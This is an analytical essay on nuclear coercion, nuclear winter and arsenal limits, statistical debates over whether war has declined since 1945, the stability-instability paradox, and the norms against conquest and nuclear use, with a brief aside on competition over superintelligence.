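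Automation also removes the people who might stop a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the report on. Another officer might trust the machine too much to do the same, and a fully automatic system would have nobody to question the warning. Hackers might trigger such a system deliberately, and engineers who wanted to use modern AI would have almost no data on real nuclear wars to train it with. Schwartz and Horowitz also mention the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Share prices recovered, but the destruction of a city by a mistaken nuclear launch could not be reversed.

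### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control, a tactic strategists call brinkmanship. In a crisis, forces go on alert, and a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre becomes more likely to start a war. A state that provokes the crisis therefore runs some risk of war even if nobody on the other side would deliberately choose one. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it, but may well pick up the oars if the first starts rocking the boat.

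Such a threat can work only if it creates a risk that is high enough to move the target but low enough for the threatener to accept. Let L_A and L_B be what the threatener and the target would lose in a catastrophe, and s_A and s_B the values they place on the stake. A risk r gives the target reason to yield if r × L_B is greater than s_B, and the threatener would rather run that risk than drop the demand if r × L_A is less than s_A. A usable risk therefore exists only if s_B/L_B is smaller than s_A/L_A. If the threatener values the stake at 2 per cent of its loss in a catastrophe and the target at 1 per cent of its own, a risk of 1.5 per cent is enough to move the target and still acceptable to the threatener. For both, a certain catastrophe would be far worse than losing the stake. In practice neither side knows the other's figures, and two governments that each think they care more may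 both keep running the risk.

A state that wants to compel another to act has to keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. Schelling's ideal device for compellence is a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off total war if it lands on the wrong number. The owner shows the enemy that nobody can stop the box until the enemy complies. The risk on each spin has to be small so that the enemy has time to comply. Schelling gives the example of a 1 per cent risk for each week of delay. At that rate, the chance of disaster reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year, so the threat suits only demands that the target can meet quickly.

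If a government threatens a shared disaster but can stop the risk whenever it likes, the target may wait for it to lose its nerve. The government also has to make the danger real, because announcing that it has gone up convinces nobody. Even then, the target may not understand what the threat is for. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) explains that Nixon wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff. He also failed to link it clearly to a demand, which left the Soviets guessing at its purpose.

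### Self-deterrence

Self-deterrence means that a state refrains from attacking because the attack would harm it even if no one retaliated. In *Self-assured destruction*, the climate scientists Robock and Toon (2012) argue that nuclear winter creates this restraint. They think an American or Russian attack could be suicidal even with the smaller arsenals planned under New START. A war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cut harvests in parts of the United States and China by about 20 per cent for four years and 10 per cent for a decade.

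If predictions of nuclear winter are right, even a perfect first strike would not be safe for the attacker. A state that destroyed every enemy missile on the ground would still have to feed its people while smoke blocked the sunlight its crops need. The effect would vary with the targets, though, because missile silos in empty country have much less around them to burn than cities do. The prospect of nuclear winter also restrains only leaders who believe in it.

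### How many warheads are too many?

*A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018) estimates how many warheads a state could use before the damage to its own society became unacceptable. Most of its assumptions favour the attacker as much as possible: every warhead hits its target, nobody retaliates, and no fallout harms the attacker. The paper puts the limit at 100 warheads per state.

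Pearce and Denkenberger consider 100 warheads more than enough to deter a rational government. Used on China's most populous cities, that many would kill at least 34 million people, or 2.5 per cent of the population. They then asked how the nuclear states would feed themselves if harvests fell by 10 per cent, trade stopped and industry collapsed. About 80 per cent of Israelis would die, along with 70 per cent of Chinese, 60 per cent of Britons and North Koreans, and half of Indians and Pakistanis. France, Russia and the United States have enough farmland to avoid this, so the American case was modelled separately. They expect that 5 million Americans would starve if the United States used 7,000 warheads abroad, 140,000 if it used 1,000, and none if it used 100.

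For the United States, the limit depends on hardship rather than deaths. Grain prices might triple, and about 5 per cent of Americans would find it extremely hard to get enough food. Pearce and Denkenberger think no government should accept that, but a government that thought it was fighting for survival might. They modelled nothing between 100 and 1,000 warheads, so 100 is a cautious round number rather than a threshold. In the six most vulnerable countries, most of the deaths come from the assumed collapse of industry and trade, and poor harvests add at most ten percentage points. The paper makes a good case that using thousands of warheads would be self-defeating, but a weaker case that using 150 would be.

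*Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) proposes a limit of about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for the whole world, whereas Pearce and Denkenberger's limit would let the nine nuclear states keep 900 warheads between them. Baum considers the climate models basically sound but notes that there is very little research on how societies would cope. Since even a small chance of a permanent collapse of civilisation would be a very large risk, he sets the limit at half the number of weapons used in the most studied regional war scenario. He would raise it if further research were reassuring.

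A total of fifty weapons would leave each nuclear state with five to ten, while most estimates of the minimum for deterrence lie between 100 and 500. Baum therefore looks for other weapons to fill the gap, such as neutron bombs that explode high above the ground, or non-contagious biological agents like anthrax. This part of the proposal is hard to accept, partly because an international treaty bans biological weapons. In *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) also reject biological retaliation as largely uncontrollable and perhaps even more repugnant than nuclear retaliation. Very small arsenals would also be easier to destroy in a first strike, which could again tempt states to attack first.

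### When only one side believes in nuclear winter

Scouras and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory consider what happens to deterrence when neither side, both sides or only one side takes nuclear winter seriously. They think neither side does today, since no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of nuclear winter. Nuclear war may therefore be a little more likely than it would be if governments feared nuclear winter, and it could be far worse than they expect.

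If both sides fear nuclear winter, a large nuclear war should become less likely. But the same fear may make each government feel freer to use a few nuclear weapons, because it expects the other to stop before the cities burn.

If only one side fears nuclear winter, the other can take advantage. Suppose the threatener in the example, whose stake is worth 2 per cent of a catastrophe against the target's 1 per cent, comes to believe that nuclear winter would triple its losses. Its stake is then worth only about 0.7 per cent, less than the target's, so it has no usable threat left. If both sides raise their expected losses by the same factor, the threatener keeps its advantage and can get its way with a smaller risk. Fear also weakens deterrence if an enemy suspects that a worried government would not retaliate. Scouras and colleagues conclude that each side would want only the other to worry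 about nuclear winter. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, and they call the size of the worried side's disadvantage highly uncertain.

Their historical example is the Soviet Union, which officially accepted the theory of nuclear winter as soon as Western scientists announced it. Soviet media used it to attack American policy, including the plan to put new missiles in Europe, but Scouras and colleagues found no record that Moscow changed its own strategy or stockpile because of it. They think the official acceptance was more likely propaganda. Baum, by contrast, cites Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that nuclear winter was one reason he wanted to reverse the arms race. Gorbachev may have been sincere even if Soviet planners in 1983 were not. Either way, a government has an incentive to spread the fear abroad and hide it at home, so its public statements are poor evidence of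 what it believes. Scouras and colleagues think this helps explain why American strategy ignores nuclear winter, as does the fact that no state can prevent it alone. They still want the United States to fund the science and reconsider its plans.

### Have nuclear threats made other states give way?

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, reports the largest test of nuclear compellence. It uses 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded some change and threatened force if it did not get it. A threat counted as successful if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear states succeeded in 20 per cent of challenger-target pairs and other states in 32 per cent. The gap is not statistically significant after allowing for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, so the data do not show that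 nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they give no sign that the weapons help either.

Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence because they cannot seize a city or free a hostage, and because using them would bring a huge international backlash. The coercer's survival is rarely in danger, so the backlash would outweigh anything it gained from the demand. In 1979, for example, American nuclear superiority did not persuade Iran to release the embassy hostages.

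The ten successes by nuclear states come from only seven crises, because the data count each pair of threatener and target separately. The 1994 ultimatum that made the Bosnian Serbs pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo counts three times, once each for the United States, Britain and France. In only two of the seven crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, did anyone even hint at using nuclear weapons. Since the 20 per cent figure covers threats of any kind by states that own nuclear weapons, we can learn very little from it about threats to use them.

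The book examines 19 crises in which at least one state made a nuclear threat through words, alerts, deployments or tests. Nine were clear failures. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Think Again*, treat the other ten as apparent successes and find that none gives unequivocal evidence that nuclear coercion works, though some reviewers have counted them as successes. President Truman never made the nuclear threat that, in a famous story, forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. Downes and Glaser say that Sechser and Fuhrmann concede two successes, in Cuba in 1962 and in the Soviet dispute with China in 1969, and call the second "feeble".

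The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear superiority in a 2013 article, which looked only at crises between nuclear states and found that the side with more warheads tended to win. An early summary of the work for the Stanton Foundation (2011) presents superiority as a complement to brinkmanship. In terms of the inequality, the superior side expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk. But a state can win a crisis without making a successful threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that the crisis data behind Kroenig's study list the 1964 rescue of hostages from the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow.

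Downes and Glaser set a stricter test. They count only cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and backed the demand with an explicit or implied nuclear threat. They find ten such threats, three of which succeeded: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

| | What the study counts | How many | Result |
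|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, statistics | Military threats that demand a change, by any state | 210 | Nuclear states succeed 20% of the time, others 32% |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, case studies | Crises with a nuclear threat | 19 | Nine failures, ten doubtful successes |
| Kroenig | Crises between nuclear states | 20 | The side with more warheads tends to win |
| Downes and Glaser | Demands backed by a nuclear threat | 10 | Three succeed |

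These samples are small. By the usual statistical standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Reclassifying a single case can also change the result noticeably. In their statistics, Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threat over Suez as two successes, because Britain and France both withdrew. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure, because they think the two countries very probably withdrew for other reasons. Both lists also end before Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

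Selection effects are a deeper problem. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, because a short player has to be exceptionally good to get into the league. Crises may work similarly. A state that is weak or cares little about the issue usually gives way early, so those that stay in until someone makes a nuclear threat tend to be well matched in strength and determination. The nuclear balance could therefore strongly affect which states enter a crisis while having almost no effect on who wins.

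Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership, which are usually the hardest to win. A model that also estimated who makes threats gave similar results. These checks help, but they cannot show how determined each government was. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser therefore separate threats the target could have foreseen from those that surprised it. Japan did not know in 1941 that it would face an atomic bomb, so the bomb could change its calculations in 1945. China had time to consider the danger before its 1969 crisis with Moscow, and the outcome depended more on what the two sides learned about each other during the crisis.

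*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that no single model fits every crisis, which may be another reason the studies disagree. Together, the studies suggest that owning nuclear weapons adds little to the ordinary threats of powerful states, and that explicit nuclear threats are rare but occasionally work. They provide little evidence about a coercing state that believes its own survival is at stake, because there are hardly any such cases.

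### When nobody can aim the harm

Schelling's argument applies even to a weapon that would also harm its owner, as in his example of two people in a rocking boat, who would both drown if it tipped over. A state could therefore try to bargain with the risk of a disaster it could not confine to its opponent, such as an epidemic. The side that cared more about the issue in dispute, or less about the disaster, would have the advantage.

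Numerical superiority would matter much less. In Kroenig's account it helps because the superior side expects to suffer less, but a contagious pathogen could reach both countries whoever had the larger stock. Protection would matter more, because a government that had secretly vaccinated its population would have a much smaller L_A, so its threats would be more believable.

A state would also find it harder to raise the risk in steps with a contagious pathogen than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can alert its bombers, move missiles or test a weapon, and then stand down when the target complies. Once a contagious pathogen has been released, the state can't recall it if the target complies, so the target has no reason to give in. The state could therefore bargain with such a weapon only before using it. This is one reason contagious agents make bad deterrents even for a ruthless government,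 and Baum excludes them from his list because they could themselves cause a global catastrophe.

One-sided fear could be a worse problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI). A government that expects to keep control of an ASI will not be deterred by the danger of losing it, while a more worried rival may slow down or make concessions. The confident government would gain this advantage even if it were wrong about the danger. Nuclear planners can study fires and smoke, but there is no ASI to study yet, so two governments could keep disagreeing about the risk until one of them builds an ASI.

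## Has war become rarer since 1945, and did fear or norms do the work?

Nuclear threats have seldom made other states give way, but nuclear weapons may have had a larger effect by making their owners too frightened to fight each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for more than forty years without openly going to war, and no war since 1945 has involved all the great powers. The Korean War came closest, with Chinese and American armies fighting each other from 1950 to 1953 and Soviet pilots secretly flying against the Americans.

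Smaller wars have continued. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict trends* (2026) counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any other year since 1946. Most were civil wars or insurgencies, but the number of conflicts between states rose from four to eight. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia among them. The count includes any conflict that causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash that reaches this threshold counts the same as the invasion of Ukraine. The number of large wars, which matter most for global catastrophic risk, could therefore have fallen even though the total number of conflicts is at a record.

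### What to divide by

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, arguing that violence of nearly every kind has fallen over the centuries. National Geographic's *Study challenges theory modern nations are less warlike* quotes his "repeated astonishment" that almost all the trends point downward. He credits stronger states, trade and wider sympathy for others, among other causes.

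Pinker measures war deaths as a share of world population. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected that this share can fall because the population grows faster than the death toll. As the Mershon Center's *An End to War* describes, Braumoeller looked instead at how often states used force against each other. The number of these uses of force rose steadily after the First World War, but so did the number of states. When he divided by the number of pairs of states that had some reason to fight (leaving out pairs like Bolivia and Botswana), he found that the rate had essentially not changed in two centuries.

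Dividing by pairs of states is also misleading when the number of states grows. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so the rate per pair would fall sharply even if the world had the same number of wars every year. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) therefore uses plain counts of wars and deaths. Deaths per head is the better measure of a person's chance of dying in a war, but the plain count seems right for judging the risk to civilisation, because what matters there is how often very large wars happen.

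### How long would a peace have to last?

Large wars are rare and their sizes vary enormously, so a long quiet period can easily be luck. In work first published in 2018, Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that two rules proposed by the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson still fit the data. New wars begin at random at a constant average rate, about one every two years. Their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x battle deaths is proportional to x^−α. For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, α is about 1.53.

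With that value of α, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls slowly as the size grows. About 30 per cent (10^−0.53) of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths go on to reach 100,000, and about 30 per cent of those reach a million. Clauset points out that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

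Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939. To test whether chance could explain this, Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so on this evidence the long peace is not unusual.

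But this test counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, while someone who credits nuclear weapons expects one specifically after 1945. If large wars had continued to occur at random at the whole period's average rate of 24 in 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in those particular 64 years would be about 15 per cent. That is too high to rule out luck by the usual standard, but it makes the long peace look considerably less ordinary than the first test does.

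Clauset also estimated that the pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically convincing, or a few decades less if there were no more large wars at all. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and adds that a model with more information, such as who fought whom and why, might shorten that time.

Braumoeller reached a similar figure by a simpler method. He counted about two "systemic" wars a century over the past five hundred years, or a risk of 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of 150 years without one is about 5 per cent, so a peace would have to last that long to be convincing evidence of a decline. Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* reports his estimate, made about seventy years after the Second World War, that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without such a war.

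This shows how little the absence of a world war can prove, but it is not evidence that the risk is unchanged. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk stayed at 2 per cent after 1945 or fell to 0.2 per cent. The chance of no systemic war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is about 19 per cent in the first case and 85 per cent in the second. That person should now put the odds at about four to one in favour of the lower risk. It can therefore be reasonable to believe that the risk has fallen long before the decline is statistically significant.

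Other statisticians do find a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used the whole range of battle deaths rather than only the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars. The University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* (2020) reports a similar analysis in which the world became more peaceful about thirty years before the study. Nuclear weapons, which both superpowers had by 1949, could explain the first date more easily than the second, which fits the end of the Cold War.

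Even Braumoeller found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he was much more worried about how far wars escalate once they start. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) summarises his book *Only the Dead*, which gives any war that passes 1,000 battle deaths about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to the combatants as the First World War. If the world continues to have 50 wars a century, the chance that one of them kills more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle within a hundred years is about 13 per cent. He argued that leaders rarely choose such wars, but escalate step by step because they don't want to lose.

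In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, a review of the book, Reiter (2020) accepted that war between states had not declined during the Cold War, but was more hopeful about what came afterwards. There had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and Reiter thought there had been no other seventeen-year period like this since before Napoleon. Two months after the review came out, Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and in 2022 Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

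### Would the memory of the last war have been enough?

If large wars did become rarer, nuclear weapons may not be the reason. In 1988 John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* that the postwar world would probably have turned out much the same without them. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who had lived through it wanted another. The only two states that could have started one had won the last and were fairly content with what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West. Both sides also believed that a small fight could easily grow into an intolerable one, whether or not it became nuclear.

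Those who disagree often say that Soviet armies would have overrun Western Europe if the United States had not had the bomb. Mueller replies that Stalin knew what American factories could do, because they had supplied his army with 409,526 trucks and half a pound of food per soldier per day. The Soviet army might have taken Paris, but the Soviet Union would have faced years of war against an economy it could not reach. Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a major conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but he argues that people who find life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

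Mueller's account of how the world wars began points to a weakness in his argument. The leaders who started them did not want years of slaughter, but expected to win quickly and with few losses, as the Germans very nearly did in 1940. A government can always hope for such a victory in a conventional war, but it is very hard to imagine one over a state with hundreds of warheads on submarines. Nuclear weapons therefore matter most when a leader is reckless or desperate. Mueller grants this, and calls the weapons "extra insurance against unlikely calamity". Since the danger of a catastrophic war lies mainly in unlikely events, that may be a larger concession than he intended. His argument also depends on the great powers being content with what they have, which Russia is not, since it wants Ukraine.

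### The stability-instability paradox

Fear of nuclear war may also make small wars more likely. The strategist Glenn Snyder suggested this in the 1960s, and it is now called the stability-instability paradox. If two states both have a secure second-strike capability, neither can gain from starting a nuclear war, so their relations are stable at the nuclear level. But neither can credibly threaten nuclear war over something minor, so a state can seize a mountain post or arm a rebel group expecting no nuclear response.

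Schelling's point about shared risk suggests an opposite effect, since the chance that a small fight will grow should discourage small fights too. Which effect is stronger depends on how firmly both sides believe in a barrier between conventional and nuclear war.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found statistical support for the paradox. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them dropped steeply, but there was more room for lower-level conflict. When only one had them, both disputes and wars were more likely. Earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with methods they considered more suitable and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely than other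 pairs to fight wars. The likelihood of minor clashes did not differ significantly either.

The figure of 2.7 million is suspect. If a data set contains no wars between nuclear pairs, a standard regression can push their estimated odds of war as close to zero as the software allows, however few such pairs there are. Counting Israel from 1967, and India and Pakistan from 1998, the years that each pair of nuclear states had coexisted added up to only about 630 by the end of 2000. If an ordinary pair went to war once in 5,000 years, we would expect about 0.1 wars in that time even if nuclear weapons had no effect, so seeing none would be almost no evidence that they prevent war. It would be stronger evidence if nuclear pairs were unusually hostile to begin with, as several of them were, but then the result depends on how the researcher measures hostility.

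Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons, apparently because states widen their interests after getting the bomb. In a 2013 article for LSE, they wrote that the work had shown them how much research on nuclear proliferation needs to be open to checking, since officials often cannot judge the statistics for themselves. Others have since checked their results, and Suh reports in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* that this emboldening effect weakens under other reasonable ways of handling differences between pairs, while the evidence that nuclear weapons deter holds up better.

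Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think the results are so mixed because most data sets leave out indirect conflict, in which a state fights through someone else. When they included it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight this way. Vietnam and Afghanistan during the Cold War are examples. So fear may have moved some wars between nuclear states into other countries instead of preventing them.

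### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil that Indian troops had left for the winter. India fought for about two months to retake them, using aircraft but ordering the pilots not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July 1999 under heavy American pressure. India says it lost 527 soldiers. Pakistan's losses are disputed, but the two countries' combined deaths probably passed 1,000, the usual threshold for calling a conflict a war.

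Kargil refutes the claim that nuclear states never fight wars with each other. It fits the paradox in that Pakistan dared to attack and India limited its response. But S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that the mechanism was different, because the danger of nuclear escalation protected Pakistan from a full Indian counter-attack and drew in foreign mediators. Pakistan has the weaker army, so it would have had most to fear from India if escalation had been out of the question.

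In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May fired missiles at targets including sites in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Four days of air combat, drone attacks and strikes on air bases followed before a ceasefire on 10 May. Far fewer soldiers died than at Kargil, but the weapons reached much further. In 1999 India would not send aircraft over the Line of Control. In 2019 it bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory, and in 2025 it hit air bases near major cities. Each crisis ended without disaster, which may have taught the Indian government that it could safely do a little more next time.

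It is hard to tell whether nuclear deterrence has made war between India and Pakistan rarer. They fought three wars between 1947 and 1971 and have fought one, the smallest, since the nuclear tests of 1998. That decline is consistent with deterrence, but they also avoided war between 1971 and 1998, and for most of that time neither had an openly declared arsenal.

### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who got in the way would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. He repeated such warnings in the following years, and in November 2024 Russia revised its published doctrine to loosen the conditions for nuclear use.

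The warnings probably had some effect. The United States and its allies refused to send troops or impose a no-fly zone, and President Joe Biden said this was to avoid a third world war. But they later supplied rocket launchers, tanks, fighter jets and long-range missiles, usually after months of worrying that each step would go too far. Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland and Romania through which the weapons came. This is close to the paradox's prediction that two nuclear powers will avoid fighting each other directly while a very large war goes on next to them. Mueller could still argue that both sides had enough reason to avoid a conventional war between Russia and NATO.

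Russia's nuclear arsenal did much less to protect it from Ukraine itself, which has no nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The Ukrainians were defending their country, and they seem to have judged that Putin would not use a nuclear weapon over such attacks. Fear of Ukrainian retaliation can't explain why he did not, since Ukraine could not respond in kind. He may have feared how NATO, China or India would respond, and perhaps he also saw little military use in a nuclear strike.

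### How a norm takes hold

Fear gives states a reason to avoid war only when the victim or an ally can hit back hard. A norm could restrain them in other cases too. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, is the standard account of how norms spread, and it describes a life cycle with three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, campaigners whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink think this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They also think it matters which states adopt it, because some norms are pointless without the countries best able to break them.

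After the tipping point, the norm spreads in a cascade, as other governments adopt it without much pressure from their own citizens because they want to look respectable or dislike standing out. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage went through all these stages. Campaigners won it in a handful of countries around 1900, and by the 1960s new states were writing it into their constitutions as a matter of course. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

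### The norm against conquest

For most of history, a state that won land in war could keep it, and other states accepted the result. The United States acquired California from Mexico this way in 1848. People outside government began the campaign to change this rule, including Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer who from 1918 wanted to "outlaw" war. In August 1928 fifteen states signed a pact in Paris renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and almost every other state soon joined.

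Germany, Italy and Japan had all signed the pact, yet within little more than a decade all three were at war for territory, even though by the one-third rule the norm should have been well past its tipping point. Their governments had adopted the norm on paper long before they changed what they believed. *The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, nevertheless treats 1928 as the turning point. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, other states refused to recognise the conquest, which they would have had little reason to do under the old rules. The Allies later tried German and Japanese leaders for waging aggressive war, and the UN Charter of 1945 banned the use of force against any state's territory.

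Hathaway and Shapiro count about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, but only about one every four years after 1948. An average state's yearly chance of losing territory to conquest fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent, a steeper drop partly because there are now many more states. Mark Zacher reported a similar change in 2001. About 80 per cent of wars over territory before 1945 ended with a transfer of territory, against about 30 per cent afterwards, and Zacher found no successful case of major expansion after 1976.

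Dan Altman's data, published in 2020, include many small seizures that earlier counts had missed. Attempts to conquer whole states almost disappeared after 1945, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than Zacher thought. Before 1945 an aggressor typically started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then it has more often seized a small one, preferably with few inhabitants and no garrison, and hoped that the victim would not fight for it. Kargil is a clear example of such a seizure, although India did fight back.

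Altman finds that small seizures of land did not decline along with big ones. They should have if states had come to believe that taking land by force was wrong, so Altman concludes that states are avoiding war rather than conquest as such. If so, conquest declined because war did, and not the other way round. I find this persuasive as an explanation of what states attempt, but less so of how other states respond, because most governments still refuse to recognise the results. Very few accept that Crimea, which Russia took almost without a fight in 2014, is Russian.

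Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was conquest of the older kind, with a large war and the annexation of four more provinces. In October 2022, the UN General Assembly condemned the annexation by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, which suggested that the norm against conquest was still strong. But in February 2025 only 93 states supported a resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the United States was among the 18 that voted against it. Finnemore and Sikkink's model ends at internalisation, so it does little to explain how norms decay. If it matters which states promote a norm, it presumably matters as much which ones abandon it.

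### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence can explain why the superpowers did not use them on each other, but not why the United States held back in Vietnam, or in Iraq in 1991, against enemies that had none. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that American leaders increasingly felt that using them was wrong, or at least that others would see it as monstrous. The Eisenhower administration resented this feeling. At a meeting in March 1953, the president and his secretary of state agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

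Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, traces the norm against using nuclear weapons to the 1950s and 1960s, when memories of Hiroshima and fallout from atmospheric tests kept people aware that these weapons were different. Scientists, peace movements and non-nuclear governments were the norm entrepreneurs. A tipping point is harder to identify. Only nine states can break the norm, so the beliefs of a few governments matter far more than whether a third of the world's states agree.

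Non-nuclear states seem to have noticed nuclear states' restraint. In *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, T. V. Paul argues that Egypt attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, partly because they did not expect their nuclear-armed opponents to respond with nuclear weapons. So a norm that makes nuclear war less likely may also make some conventional wars more likely.

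Leaders may have had practical rather than moral reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, asked his staff what it would take to stop Iraqi troops in the desert with nuclear weapons. They told him that destroying a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of them. Leaders may also have worried that using one would encourage others to do so later. These reasons would produce the same record of non-use as a taboo, but only as long as nuclear weapons were not very useful.

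### Testing the taboo on the public

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tried to separate a taboo against using nuclear weapons from a calculation of their military usefulness. They gave three groups of Americans an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Both attacks were expected to kill the same number of Syrians. The nuclear attack had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory in every group's story, while the conventional attack had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the group.

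When nuclear and conventional attacks were equally effective, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack was only half as likely to succeed, about half preferred the nuclear one, and roughly three quarters said they would approve of it if the president had already ordered it. Few respondents treated nuclear use as unthinkable. Those who opposed it mostly feared that it would set a precedent that others might follow.

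In a second study, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked about a much larger attack. In their scenario, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the same number as at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but the advance stalls, and generals expect to lose another 20,000 soldiers on the way to Tehran. The alternative is a nuclear attack on Mashhad, Iran's second city, to shock the government into surrender. About 56 per cent of Americans preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 per cent did when it would kill two million. In another version, where conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, about two thirds preferred it to the invasion.

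The difference between 56 per cent and two thirds suggests only a slight special dislike of nuclear weapons. Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty changed surprisingly few answers. The stories do push people towards the bomb, since it is certain to work in them and they include little about what might follow. People also answer surveys without having to live with the result. Still, these studies make it hard to believe that public revulsion would stop a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon to save American soldiers.

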